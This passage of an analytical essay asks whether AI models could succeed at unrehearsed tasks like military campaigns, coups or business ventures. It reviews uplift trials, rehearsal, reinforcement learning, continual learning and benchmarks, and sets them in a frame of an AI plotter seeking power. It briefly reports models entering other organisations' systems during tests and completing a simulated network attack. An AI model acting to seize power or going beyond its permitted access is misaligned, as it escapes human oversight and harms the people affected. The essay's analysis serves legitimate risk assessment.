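In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins adds that nobody succeeded in building the laser with help from a middleman who had not built one himself. A chatbot that advises a beginner is a similar middleman, because it can pass on what other people have written but has never used the tools itself.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help novices acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of this kind of work, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks,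 without a teacher, and could repeat each task as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

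Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimate that access to the models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The estimate calls for some caution because they did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The group with models also showed other signs of a modest benefit. It had more people at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, and it succeeded about six days earlier on one task.

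Over the eight weeks, participants with language models came to think less of the models' help, while those without came to think more of it. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching somebody do a task may convey know-how that text does not. They also note that an expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask a better question, while a beginner may not know enough to do either.

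One result counts against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues expected one task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the group with only the internet succeeded at it, as did 69% of the group with models. Beginners may be able to use videos, instructions and repeated attempts to teach themselves a skill that experts normally pass on in person.

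The trial can't show what a model does with the written record when it acts for itself, because people did all the physical work. Both groups could read and practise, so the difference between them measures only how much a model adds to a search engine. The strongest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks, and newer models have since replaced both. Someone with a newer model, or more practice at questioning one, might do better. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so a real project would be harder.

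The trial also provides little evidence about tasks people do mainly through words. Much of a general's or a founder's work is persuading, negotiating and deciding, and a model doesn't need anyone else's hands for that. Collins's laser builders and Hong's novices, by contrast, failed when they had to turn words into a working object.

### Defenders can read it too

Both an AI and a human first-timer can read whatever was written down. In 1968 Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, which he described as a political cookery book. *Coup it yourself*, a review in The Spectator at the time, calls it "brilliantly clever, cynically methodical" and predicts that it will sell well. The book's list of 73 coups in 46 countries over ten years alarmed the reviewer. The New Yorker found the book "wicked, truthful, and entertaining", as quoted by Lawfare.

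The book has stayed in print for more than half a century, and people other than plotters have found it useful. Harvard University Press, which published a revised edition of Luttwak's *Coup d'État* in 2016, claims that the original "inspired anti-coup precautions around the world", but this is a publisher's marketing and is hard to check. A reviewer in the Times Literary Supplement thought the book contained as much wisdom about stopping a coup as about staging one. James Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-Proofing* describes how rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves against coups, but rulers were guarding against their own officers long before Luttwak's book appeared in 1968.

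Plotters reportedly read it as well. A review by IGC Publishing (2022) repeats a story that people have found bloodied copies among the possessions of failed coup leaders. Luttwak answered that those readers had not followed his advice closely enough, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if the story is true, it leaves out any successful plotters who owned a copy.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the handbook helped rulers or plotters more. When a coup fails, the government can question the people behind it and read their letters, and it has good reason to keep what it learns secret. A plotter, human or AI, who had read every published account would still not know what the government had learned.

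## Can a model practise before its first real attempt?

Reading can't teach what nobody wrote down, but people can also rehearse something they have never done. Armed forces and teaching hospitals rely on rehearsal, and some have tried to measure how much it helps.

### Pilots, admirals and surgeons

The United States Air Force lost about 1,737 aircraft in combat during the Vietnam War. *Red Flag*, an Air Force article by Nathan Byrnes, cites a study that found a crew's first ten combat missions were the most dangerous. So in 1975 the Air Force started Red Flag, an exercise over the Nevada desert, to give crews those ten missions in advance. Visiting crews attack mock airfields and missile sites while specially trained pilots copy the tactics of likely enemies. A system tracks the simulated kills, and the crews review the results together afterwards.

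Byrnes reports that the Air Force lost only about 43 aircraft in combat between the first Red Flag and about 2016, and gives the exercise much of the credit. But the Air Force fought those later wars against different enemies and with better aircraft, so comparing losses before and after Red Flag began can't show how much practice contributed. In *Red Flag’s 50th Anniversary*, Cummings quotes the exercise's commander as saying that past participants often tell him their first combat was hard but not as hard as Red Flag, though he could hear this only from people who returned from combat.

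How much rehearsal helps also depends on why the first ten missions were so dangerous. If crews learned quickly in combat, rehearsal should help a lot. It would help less if the enemy shot down the least able crews early, so that the crews still flying by the eleventh mission had been better from the start.

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College, a school for officers, played out campaigns against Japan, and each year ended with a month-long "Big Game". Chester Nimitz, who studied there in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told the college in 1960 that its students had rehearsed the war so often that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except the kamikaze attacks near the end. Sea History (2020), which quotes the remark, notes that he was playing to his audience. The remark also can't be quite true, since the attack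 on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet.

An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the remark part of a myth and argues that the games mattered mainly because they shaped a generation of officers, many of whom had never thought about aircraft or submarines before. The naval analyst Norman Friedman goes further in *Winning a Future War* (2018), arguing that the games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to turning a battleship navy into one built around aircraft carriers. In a separate article for the Hoover Institution, he reports that comments on the 1933 Big Game led the head of the navy to revise the war plan into the one it carried out in 1943–45. He contrasts this with Britain's naval college, where students played one game and heard a single lecture on naval aviation, and says that Britain's record in carrier warfare was not generally outstanding. The two navies also had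 different ships, budgets and enemies, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Japanese officers rehearsed too, but according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, they used the results as evidence for plans their leaders already favoured. The best-known story comes from the airman Mitsuo Fuchida, who told it after the war. In a game before the Battle of Midway, an umpire ruled that American bombers had scored nine hits on Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who presided over the games, overruled him and reduced the number to three. In the real battle the Americans sank all four carriers. Historians have found other parts of Fuchida's account unreliable, but people do learn little from a rehearsal if someone overrules unwelcome results.

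Surgery provides better evidence, because researchers can randomly choose who rehearses. *Simulator training and residents' first laparoscopic hysterectomy* (Jokinen, Mikkola and Härkki, 2019) followed 20 trainee gynaecologists in Finland up to their first keyhole operation to remove a womb. All 20 took the same online course and practised basic movements on a simulator. Half also rehearsed the full operation on the simulator, nearly all of them ten times. Two assessors then scored videos of the real operations without knowing who had rehearsed.

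The trainees who had rehearsed averaged 17.0 on a scale of general technique from 6 to 30, and those who had not averaged 11.2. On an overall rating from 0 to 100, with a young specialist's skill as the reference, the rehearsed group scored 55 and the other group 30. Both groups had taken the same course, so the difference comes close to measuring what practice adds to reading.

The comparison is imperfect because, by chance, the trainees who rehearsed had already done about 26 keyhole procedures, against 12 for the others, though they had been no better at the basic simulator tasks. The two groups didn't clearly differ in operating time, blood loss or complications. Trainees' simulator scores also didn't predict how well they operated on patients. A senior doctor assisted these first-timers at every operation.

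Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Laparoscopic training on virtual-reality simulators or live pigs*, directly compared study with practice. They randomly assigned 36 novices in Shanghai to three groups and gave each group six hours of training. One group used simulators, one operated on anaesthetised pigs, and one had a lecture, textbooks and videos. Two weeks later, everyone removed a gallbladder from a pig's liver. The simulator group averaged 9.0 out of 16 points, the pig group 9.3 and the study group 4.6.

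In the terms used for the four generals, the rehearsed first-timers did about twice as well as the readers. The test favoured practice because it mostly tested manual skill, and nobody operated on a patient. But two earlier trials, with 16 and 20 trainees, used real patients, and simulator practice reduced errors in both, according to the review *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*.

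### How scored attempts become skill

A computer program can rehearse far more often than a surgeon can. The clearest example is AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2018. Karvonen's chess model learned from records of human games, but AlphaZero had no records. Its developers gave it only the rules, and it learned by playing against itself:

1. AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose weights are random. For any position, the network produces a probability *p* for each legal move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
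2. Before each move, the program looks ahead. It runs 800 simulated continuations, guided by the network's estimates, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts give a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guesses because they take the consequences into account.
3. The program picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends with a result *z* of +1, 0 or −1.
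4. Training adjusts the weights so that *v* moves closer to *z*, and *p* moves closer to π.

For one position, training reduces the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small term that stops the weights from growing too large. Suppose the network rated a position at v = 0.2 and gave a certain move a probability of p = 20%, but the search devoted π = 60% of its effort to that move and the player went on to win (z = 1). The first part of the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, which training reduces by raising the network's estimate of the position. Training also raises the move's probability towards 60%. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better targets for the next round of training.

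AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess engines, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Developers apply a simpler form of reinforcement learning to language models, usually without the search. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training reinforces or discourages each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the average. Suppose a model writes a program eight times and two versions pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces each success with a strength of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a strength of 0.25.

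If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. So this kind of practice works best on tasks that the model already gets right some of the time. Developers can get around this by starting with easier versions of a task or, if somebody can define partial success, by giving credit for it.

Chess suits this method unusually well because the simulation is the game itself, a computer can score every game with certainty, and the program can easily set up the pieces again millions of times. If a simulator differs from the world, the learner may pick up habits that work only in the simulator. If the score is wrong, training reinforces whatever earns a high score, just as overruling the umpire might convince an admiral that his plan was sound. If starting again takes a lot of resources, the learner gets few attempts. The Romans, for example, lost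 whole fleets in their early lessons in naval warfare.

### Which parts of a campaign can a model rehearse?

A military campaign, a coup and a business venture each combine many kinds of work, and some are much more like chess than others. Roughly, they compare like this:

| Kind of work | Does a simulator match reality? | Can a computer score it? | Are there many fresh starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
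| Writing software | Yes, the program is real | Largely, with tests | Yes |
| Testing the security of a computer network | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Planning an army's supplies | Partly | Largely | Yes |
| Persuading a stranger in one conversation | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Judging whether officers will obey an order | Hardly | Only after the event | No |
| Winning allies and keeping them | Hardly | Slowly and roughly | No |

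Computer networks are easy to copy, so researchers can build a realistic one, let a model attack it and then restore it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and that a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May.

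With only ten attempts each, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But either result shows that a model can carry out a long plan in which each step depends on the ones before. If the steps were equally hard and their chances of success independent, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would get each step right about 96% of the time, and one that finished 6 times in 10 about 98%. A small gain in reliability at each step therefore makes a big difference to how often a model finishes.

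The simulated network had no defenders, so the test did not include an opponent who adapts. AISI was also measuring the models rather than training them, though a developer can use the same kind of network for training. An exercise can also reach real systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

Allies are much harder to simulate than networks. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook studied a small part of the problem in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for Europe and usually need one another's help. They trained a program purely by self-play on a version without conversation. It became stronger than people in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game its way of playing didn't fit with that of programs that had learned from human games.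 A player needs partners who expect the same things, and the program had trained only with copies of itself.

The company's later program for the full game, including conversation, combined self-play with records of human games and messages. It finished in the top tenth of players who played more than one game in an online league. So a model can practise some of what it takes to win allies, if it also learns how people behave. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner after a few hours, and betrayed players lose only a game.

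Developers could try having language models play real people. A model could then rehearse a negotiation thousands of times. But a simulated colonel in a coup would be based only on what people have written about colonels, and the most important facts are probably ones the real colonel has told nobody. Practising against the simulation could even do harm if it made a model confident about what the real colonel would do.

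A company with millions of users may not need a simulator for a model to practise persuading strangers, because it has millions of real conversations. It can often see within minutes whether somebody clicked, paid or changed their answer. A founder's sales pitch is more like this than a general's attempt to form an alliance is, since there are many customers and a failed pitch does little harm.

A model could rehearse every part of a campaign that can be rehearsed, but it would still have to combine those parts for the first time in the real attempt, as new rocket companies do at their first launch.

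### Can a model learn on the job?

People also keep learning after the real task begins. A general who loses a skirmish in the first week of a campaign may fight differently in the second week. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, and researchers disagree about how much this handicaps it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models' failure to retain what they learn from practice is a huge problem. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to help produce his show. He rated them five out of ten at simple tasks such as tidying up transcripts, which impressed him. But they never got better, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. When he wrote an essay with a model and corrected its first few paragraphs,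 its suggestions improved, but the improvement vanished when the session ended.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. In his version, each pupil gets only one attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil has to read the notes and play Charlie Parker. No pupil would learn to play from the notes, however good they became.

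The comparison is strongest for skills that people can't put into words, like the ones Collins found among laser builders. It is weaker for work done in text, where notes can record nearly everything. Patel grants that this is true of software, though even there he has seen a model undo an improvement because its summary of earlier work left out the reason for it. Copies of a model also start with the same abilities, unlike his pupils, so notes that help one copy should help the others.

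Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below the post that training by scored attempts could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks current models judge their own results less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience. He considers these differences of degree and thinks both are shrinking.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect AI systems to learn more from experience than from human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models are running out of useful human text, and that learning only from human data can't take them far beyond what people already know. They want AI systems to learn from long streams of their own experience, scored by real-world results. For example, someone who judges a cake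 by eating it can reward an unfamiliar recipe that turns out well, while someone who only reads the recipe has to rely on what people already believe about cooking.

The results from 2026 fit this best where outcomes are known soon. Models have improved quickly at programming and at attacks on test networks, where a computer can check the outcome, although more training text and larger models probably helped too. Nobody has shown anything similar for alliances or campaigns, where the outcome may take years and may be hard to judge.

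Developers could in principle keep adjusting a model's weights as it works. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Training on user feedback is also risky, since some users would deliberately teach a model bad behaviour. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers often leave the original weights alone and add a small set of new ones. This works for small changes but not for large ones.

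Researchers at Google have tried networks in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes one of their tests, in which a model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, the language from the grammar-book experiments. An ordinary model that kept everything in its context lost much of its Manchu when it moved on to Kalamang. A version with weights that changed at several speeds kept nearly all of it. The networks were small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and as of early 2026 no leading model learned this way.

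Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the Google work was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. He pointed out that people still had to prepare the training data, while a person on the job works out for herself what to learn. But Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that in 2026 researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way". Patel gave AI an even chance of matching people in any office job by 2032.

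### Can imitation teach a model to learn?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model can't pick up this ability by imitating people. Suppose the training text includes a mathematician's notebooks from the years when she developed a new theory. Her brain changed from page to page. A model that imitates her has to produce every page with the same weights, so it copies the results of her learning but lacks the process that produced them.

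Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers remove every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training text, then put several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The model produces each word by passing the whole text through a fixed number of layers. Each concept in linear algebra depends on others that were also absent from its training, so understanding one may take more steps than there are layers. A student would spend weeks on the same books, and by the end she would understand sentences that had meant nothing to her at the start.

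Critics reply that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. It can write down a partial explanation, read it back as context and build on it, so the chain of steps can be much longer than the number of layers. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that it can use later. Byrnes answers that the model's notes are just like more pages of a textbook, which it has to make sense of from scratch for every word it writes.

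Nobody has tested this directly. The closest evidence is from the Kalamang tests, which show that a model can learn a lot from its context alone. But a new language mostly supplies new words for familiar things. A better test would be to give a model trained only on old text, like some of those in Underwood and colleagues' study, a textbook on a subject invented later.

For a model in a war, whether it can practise beforehand matters mainly if the situation calls for new concepts. Most surprises in a campaign are probably new facts, such as an enemy division in an unexpected place, and a model can take in new facts from its context without changing its weights.

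### Notes and many copies

Others think models don't need to change their weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia who can't form new memories and get by with diaries and whiteboards. Models can read their notes much faster than people can and keep far more in view at once.

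Suppose a model can hold a million tokens (words or parts of words) in its context and needs half of that for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes a thousand tokens of notes on each, its notes will fill the other half in 50 days. It can also store longer records elsewhere and look them up. By the time the space runs out, its developer may have a newer model that can hold more or condense the old notes without losing what matters.

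The benefit then depends on how good the notes are. In the SkillsBench tests, agents that wrote their own guides before attempting the task did worse than agents without guides. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) tested lessons drawn from experience instead. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted scientific programming problems several times, and the researchers compared its successes with its failures. Another model turned the differences into general procedures, such as ways to avoid mismatched tables of numbers. The researchers kept a procedure only if it helped on a separate set of problems.

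With the procedures in its context, a larger model with 27 billion weights solved about 5 more of the 80 problems than it did without them. The small model, whose mistakes had supplied the procedures, solved 7 either way. The larger model then followed the procedures to write about 2,100 worked solutions. After training on these, the small model solved 16 problems without seeing any procedures. When trained instead on solutions the larger model had written without the procedures, it solved 11.

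The small model benefited only when its weights changed, as Byrnes would expect, while the larger one benefited from notes alone, as his critics would expect. Leading models are far stronger than either, so they may get more from notes. But the lessons concerned ordinary programming errors rather than new concepts, and the procedures led to only one extra solution on the 30 problems that the researchers had kept out of the whole process. People also designed and ran every stage, so this was far from a model learning from its work unaided.

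Patel expects that once a model can learn on the job, copies of it doing different jobs will pool what they learn, so that one system in effect learns every job at once. Human organisations do this badly, because an employee can't pass on her skill by handing over her files. With pooled experience, a model might need far more examples than a person to learn a task and still learn it sooner.

Copies of a model can pool their experience of things that happen often. Together they could negotiate with thousands of suppliers in a week, and the lessons might carry over to other kinds of bargaining. But until one of them has commanded a real army, they can share only what they have read and rehearsed.

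## How do models do when the situation is new to them?

To test how a model handles something it cannot have read about, researchers have invented puzzle games, card games and international crises. They have also tested people on some of these. The puzzle games are the furthest from real life, but they give the clearest comparison between a model and a human first-timer.

### Games without instructions

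In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers kept out words, numbers, cultural conventions (such as green meaning "go") and anything close to an existing game, so knowledge from books should help very little.

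*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines the score for each level as the number of actions a typical successful person took, divided by the number the model took, and squared. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that needed 50 scores 4%. A level the model never finishes scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

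The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So some ordinary people can solve each game at first sight, but an ordinary person may not be able to solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

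At launch no model reached 1%, and the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives them 0.43% and 0.18%. Then the scores rose very quickly:

| When (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
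| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores come from the same 55 games, which the foundation keeps private. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only what it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI examined this set-up in July and found that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and also dropped the oldest actions once the record passed 175,000 characters. So the model had to work out the game again at each action from its notes and a partial record. In the other set-up, the model keeps its reasoning from one action to the next, and when the record gets too long, the software summarises the older parts.

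ARC Prize defended the standard set-up in July as the fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, but it now publishes both scores. The second set-up seems closer to the conditions people played under, because human testers remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that even at its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and 35.2% when it couldn't. Its weights didn't change in either case. In games of a few hundred moves, a model that remembers its own reasoning apparently needs no other way to learn as it plays.

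Astra also learned the games from less experience than people did. At its highest reasoning setting, with its memory tools, it took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Human testers were much cheaper, though, at about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. Astra's run at that setting cost $17,332, or roughly $315 a game.

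### How new were the games?

The private games were new to Astra, but the type of game may not have been. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained the model on similar puzzles, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built around common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits a model that has trained on similar puzzles. If so, Opus 5 would be a rehearsed first-timer by the definitions used for the four generals. The same may be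 true of Astra, since only OpenAI knows what it trained on.

The foundation believes something similar happened to its two earlier tests. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the instructions never mentioned this code.

People had some practice too, because many of the testers must have played video games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) paid 64 people to play the 25 public games while saying their thoughts aloud, and collected 144 successful attempts. In about a quarter of them, the player compared something in the game to something outside it. One player thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea. Models made such comparisons about as often, in 26 of 119 successful attempts. One compared a game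 to peg solitaire.

People worked out 4% of the rules before seeing them operate. The models in Liu and colleagues' comparison worked out 7% to 11%, depending on the model and the software around it. So the games did not exclude prior knowledge, and the models benefited from it at least as much as the people did. Models and people also recovered from mistakes at similar rates. People corrected 11 of the 15 wrong conclusions they voiced, and successful models corrected 451 of 593. The totals of 15 and 593 aren't comparable, since people don't say everything they think.

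People and models differed most in precision. In half of their attempts, people described some rule only roughly, for example that an enemy follows the player's path, without working out how far behind it stays. Models did so in 14% of theirs, and they often wrote down exact distances and timings. Liu and colleagues counted only successful attempts, and an AI model did much of the sorting, though human checks of samples found few errors.

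The early scores may also have reflected trouble with pictures and space as much as with unfamiliar situations. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recreated five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as they could in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the public games are easier than the private ones and the text versions weren't exact copies. Still, the text result makes it hard to argue that language models of early 2026 could not discover unfamiliar rules.

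### New card games with written rules

A general in a new war usually knows what counts as winning and has to work out how. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested models in that position. They wrote a program that invents two-player betting games related to poker, and gave twelve models the rulebook for each of 50 new games. In one game, players hold three cards each from a deck of eight, may peek at an opponent's card at the risk of having to pay a chip, and lose three points for every king they hold at the end. A player has to plan several stages ahead while knowing only part of the opponent's hand.

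The models played more than 40,000 matches. Astra came first, but its lead over the next three was too small to be sure of. The best model finished about three chips a game ahead of the worst, an older open one. The gap between strong and weak models was wider in games where the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.

For 27 games, the researchers could calculate a perfect strategy, one that no opponent can exploit. The strongest models did as well against this strategy as a perfect player would, while weaker models lost. So the strongest models can read the rules of a game they have never seen and play it about as well as possible, at least when the game is small enough to solve.

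No people took part, and the models had presumably read a lot about poker. Each match was a single deal against a stranger, so the models had little chance to learn how their opponents behaved. Shadarevian and colleagues found that reasoning about the opponent did not yet help. The games also lacked an enemy who adapts, which is what makes many wars new.

### Familiar tasks with something changed

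Invented games differ from what a model has read in many ways. Chess allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can make a position strange without changing any rule. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. The first came from well-known openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, the researchers started games with ten random moves by each side. For the third, they scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces a side across the board, producing positions that would hardly ever arise in a real game.

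Researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the best move in chess positions and used a chess engine to measure how much each move weakened the player's position. Every model got worse as the positions became less familiar. When the pieces were scattered across the board, models using little or no reasoning played about as badly as a program that picks legal moves at random. They also proposed illegal moves far more often, even though the pieces move the same way in every position. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5, but each unit of reasoning helped it less in unfamiliar positions.

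Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people, but human chess masters also depend on familiar patterns, at least for memory. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that masters are much better than weaker players at rebuilding a real position after a few seconds' look, and that they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A master would surely still play legal moves from a random position, though.

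Performance falls even more steeply in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five leading models the same 80 problems in different programming languages. In Python and JavaScript, which make up much of the code on the internet, the best models solved all of them. Hobbyists invented the other languages mainly for amusement, and the best result in those was 11.2%, in Befunge, whose programs run in several directions across a two-dimensional grid.

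An experienced Python programmer would presumably struggle with Befunge too, but she could run her attempts and see what happened. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six agents on the same kind of problem. They scored similarly on ordinary programming tests but very differently on the unfamiliar languages. The leading agents coped by writing a program that writes the program, which makes the task familiar again for an agent that can do this in Python.

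Changed rules also cause trouble for people, and can hurt experts more than novices. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play altered versions of bridge against a computer. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that changes to the deep structure of the game gave the experts more trouble than the novices, who suffered more from changes in how the game looked. In her 1998 paper *Expertise as mental set*, Jennifer Wiley says the harmful change was to the bidding procedure. She also cites a study in which expert accountants who had just read about a tax law disallowing some standard deductions were less likely than novices to apply it correctly.

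Frensch and Sternberg's expert bridge players still beat the novices at the altered game. Bilalić and colleagues add that an expert at bridge is not yet an expert at altered bridge, so trouble with the altered game doesn't show that experts are inflexible at what they know. They tested experts' flexibility with chess problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Seeing the familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and they did only as well as much weaker players. But the effect was smaller for stronger players. If this holds in other fields, people with a little experience may be more likely than people with a lot to miss a better solution when they see a familiar one.

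The models lost far more of their advantage than the bridge experts did. The experts still played better than beginners when the rules changed, but models that answered quickly did no better than random moves when the chess pieces were in odd places. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the bridge players had whole games to adjust and the models had only one try at each position.

### Models that stop at a date

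Nobody can test whether a current model would have discovered relativity, because it has read about relativity. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text written up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Nobody has reported a model that passes this test.

Several groups have built models trained only on text from before a certain date, including the ones in Underwood and colleagues' study. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language from 1991, after seeing a few examples. Its correct programs were mostly one line long or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than similar models trained on modern text. In one success, it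 saw a program that scrambles a message by shifting each letter, and wrote one to unscramble it by changing an addition to a subtraction.

This is a small success, but it is the kind that sceptics doubt is possible, because the model had read nothing about programming languages. Models trained only on old text are far smaller than the leading ones, partly because much less old text survives, so their failures are weak evidence of what a stronger model would do. Their successes also need checking, because scanned books often contain modern introductions and wrongly dated pages, which can leak facts from after the cut-off date into the training text.

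### Running a company, a shop and a civilisation

In the tests so far, a model solves one puzzle at a time. But managing something takes hundreds of decisions, and a bad one may not cause trouble until much later.

In an early experiment, reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o and 344 people, a mix of students and bank executives, act as chief executive of a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, such as profit and market share, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. The model had planned for steady conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as the collapse in demand at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which are the part of the job that is hardest to learn from precedent.

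Vending-Bench, published by Andon Labs in 2025, is a longer test in which the model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, ended with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But in its worst run, Claude finished with less than it started with. Models misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and some never recovered. One wrote to the FBI to report the daily fee as a crime. The human had no comparable breakdown.

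Vending-Bench's human baseline was one person playing for five hours, which is a weak comparison, and the benchmark has changed since. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on a later version that lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn several times as much.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's assets fell from $1,000 to under $800. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that the shop could buy for $15, the model said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. First-time shopkeepers might make some of these mistakes, but few would pass up the $100 offer.

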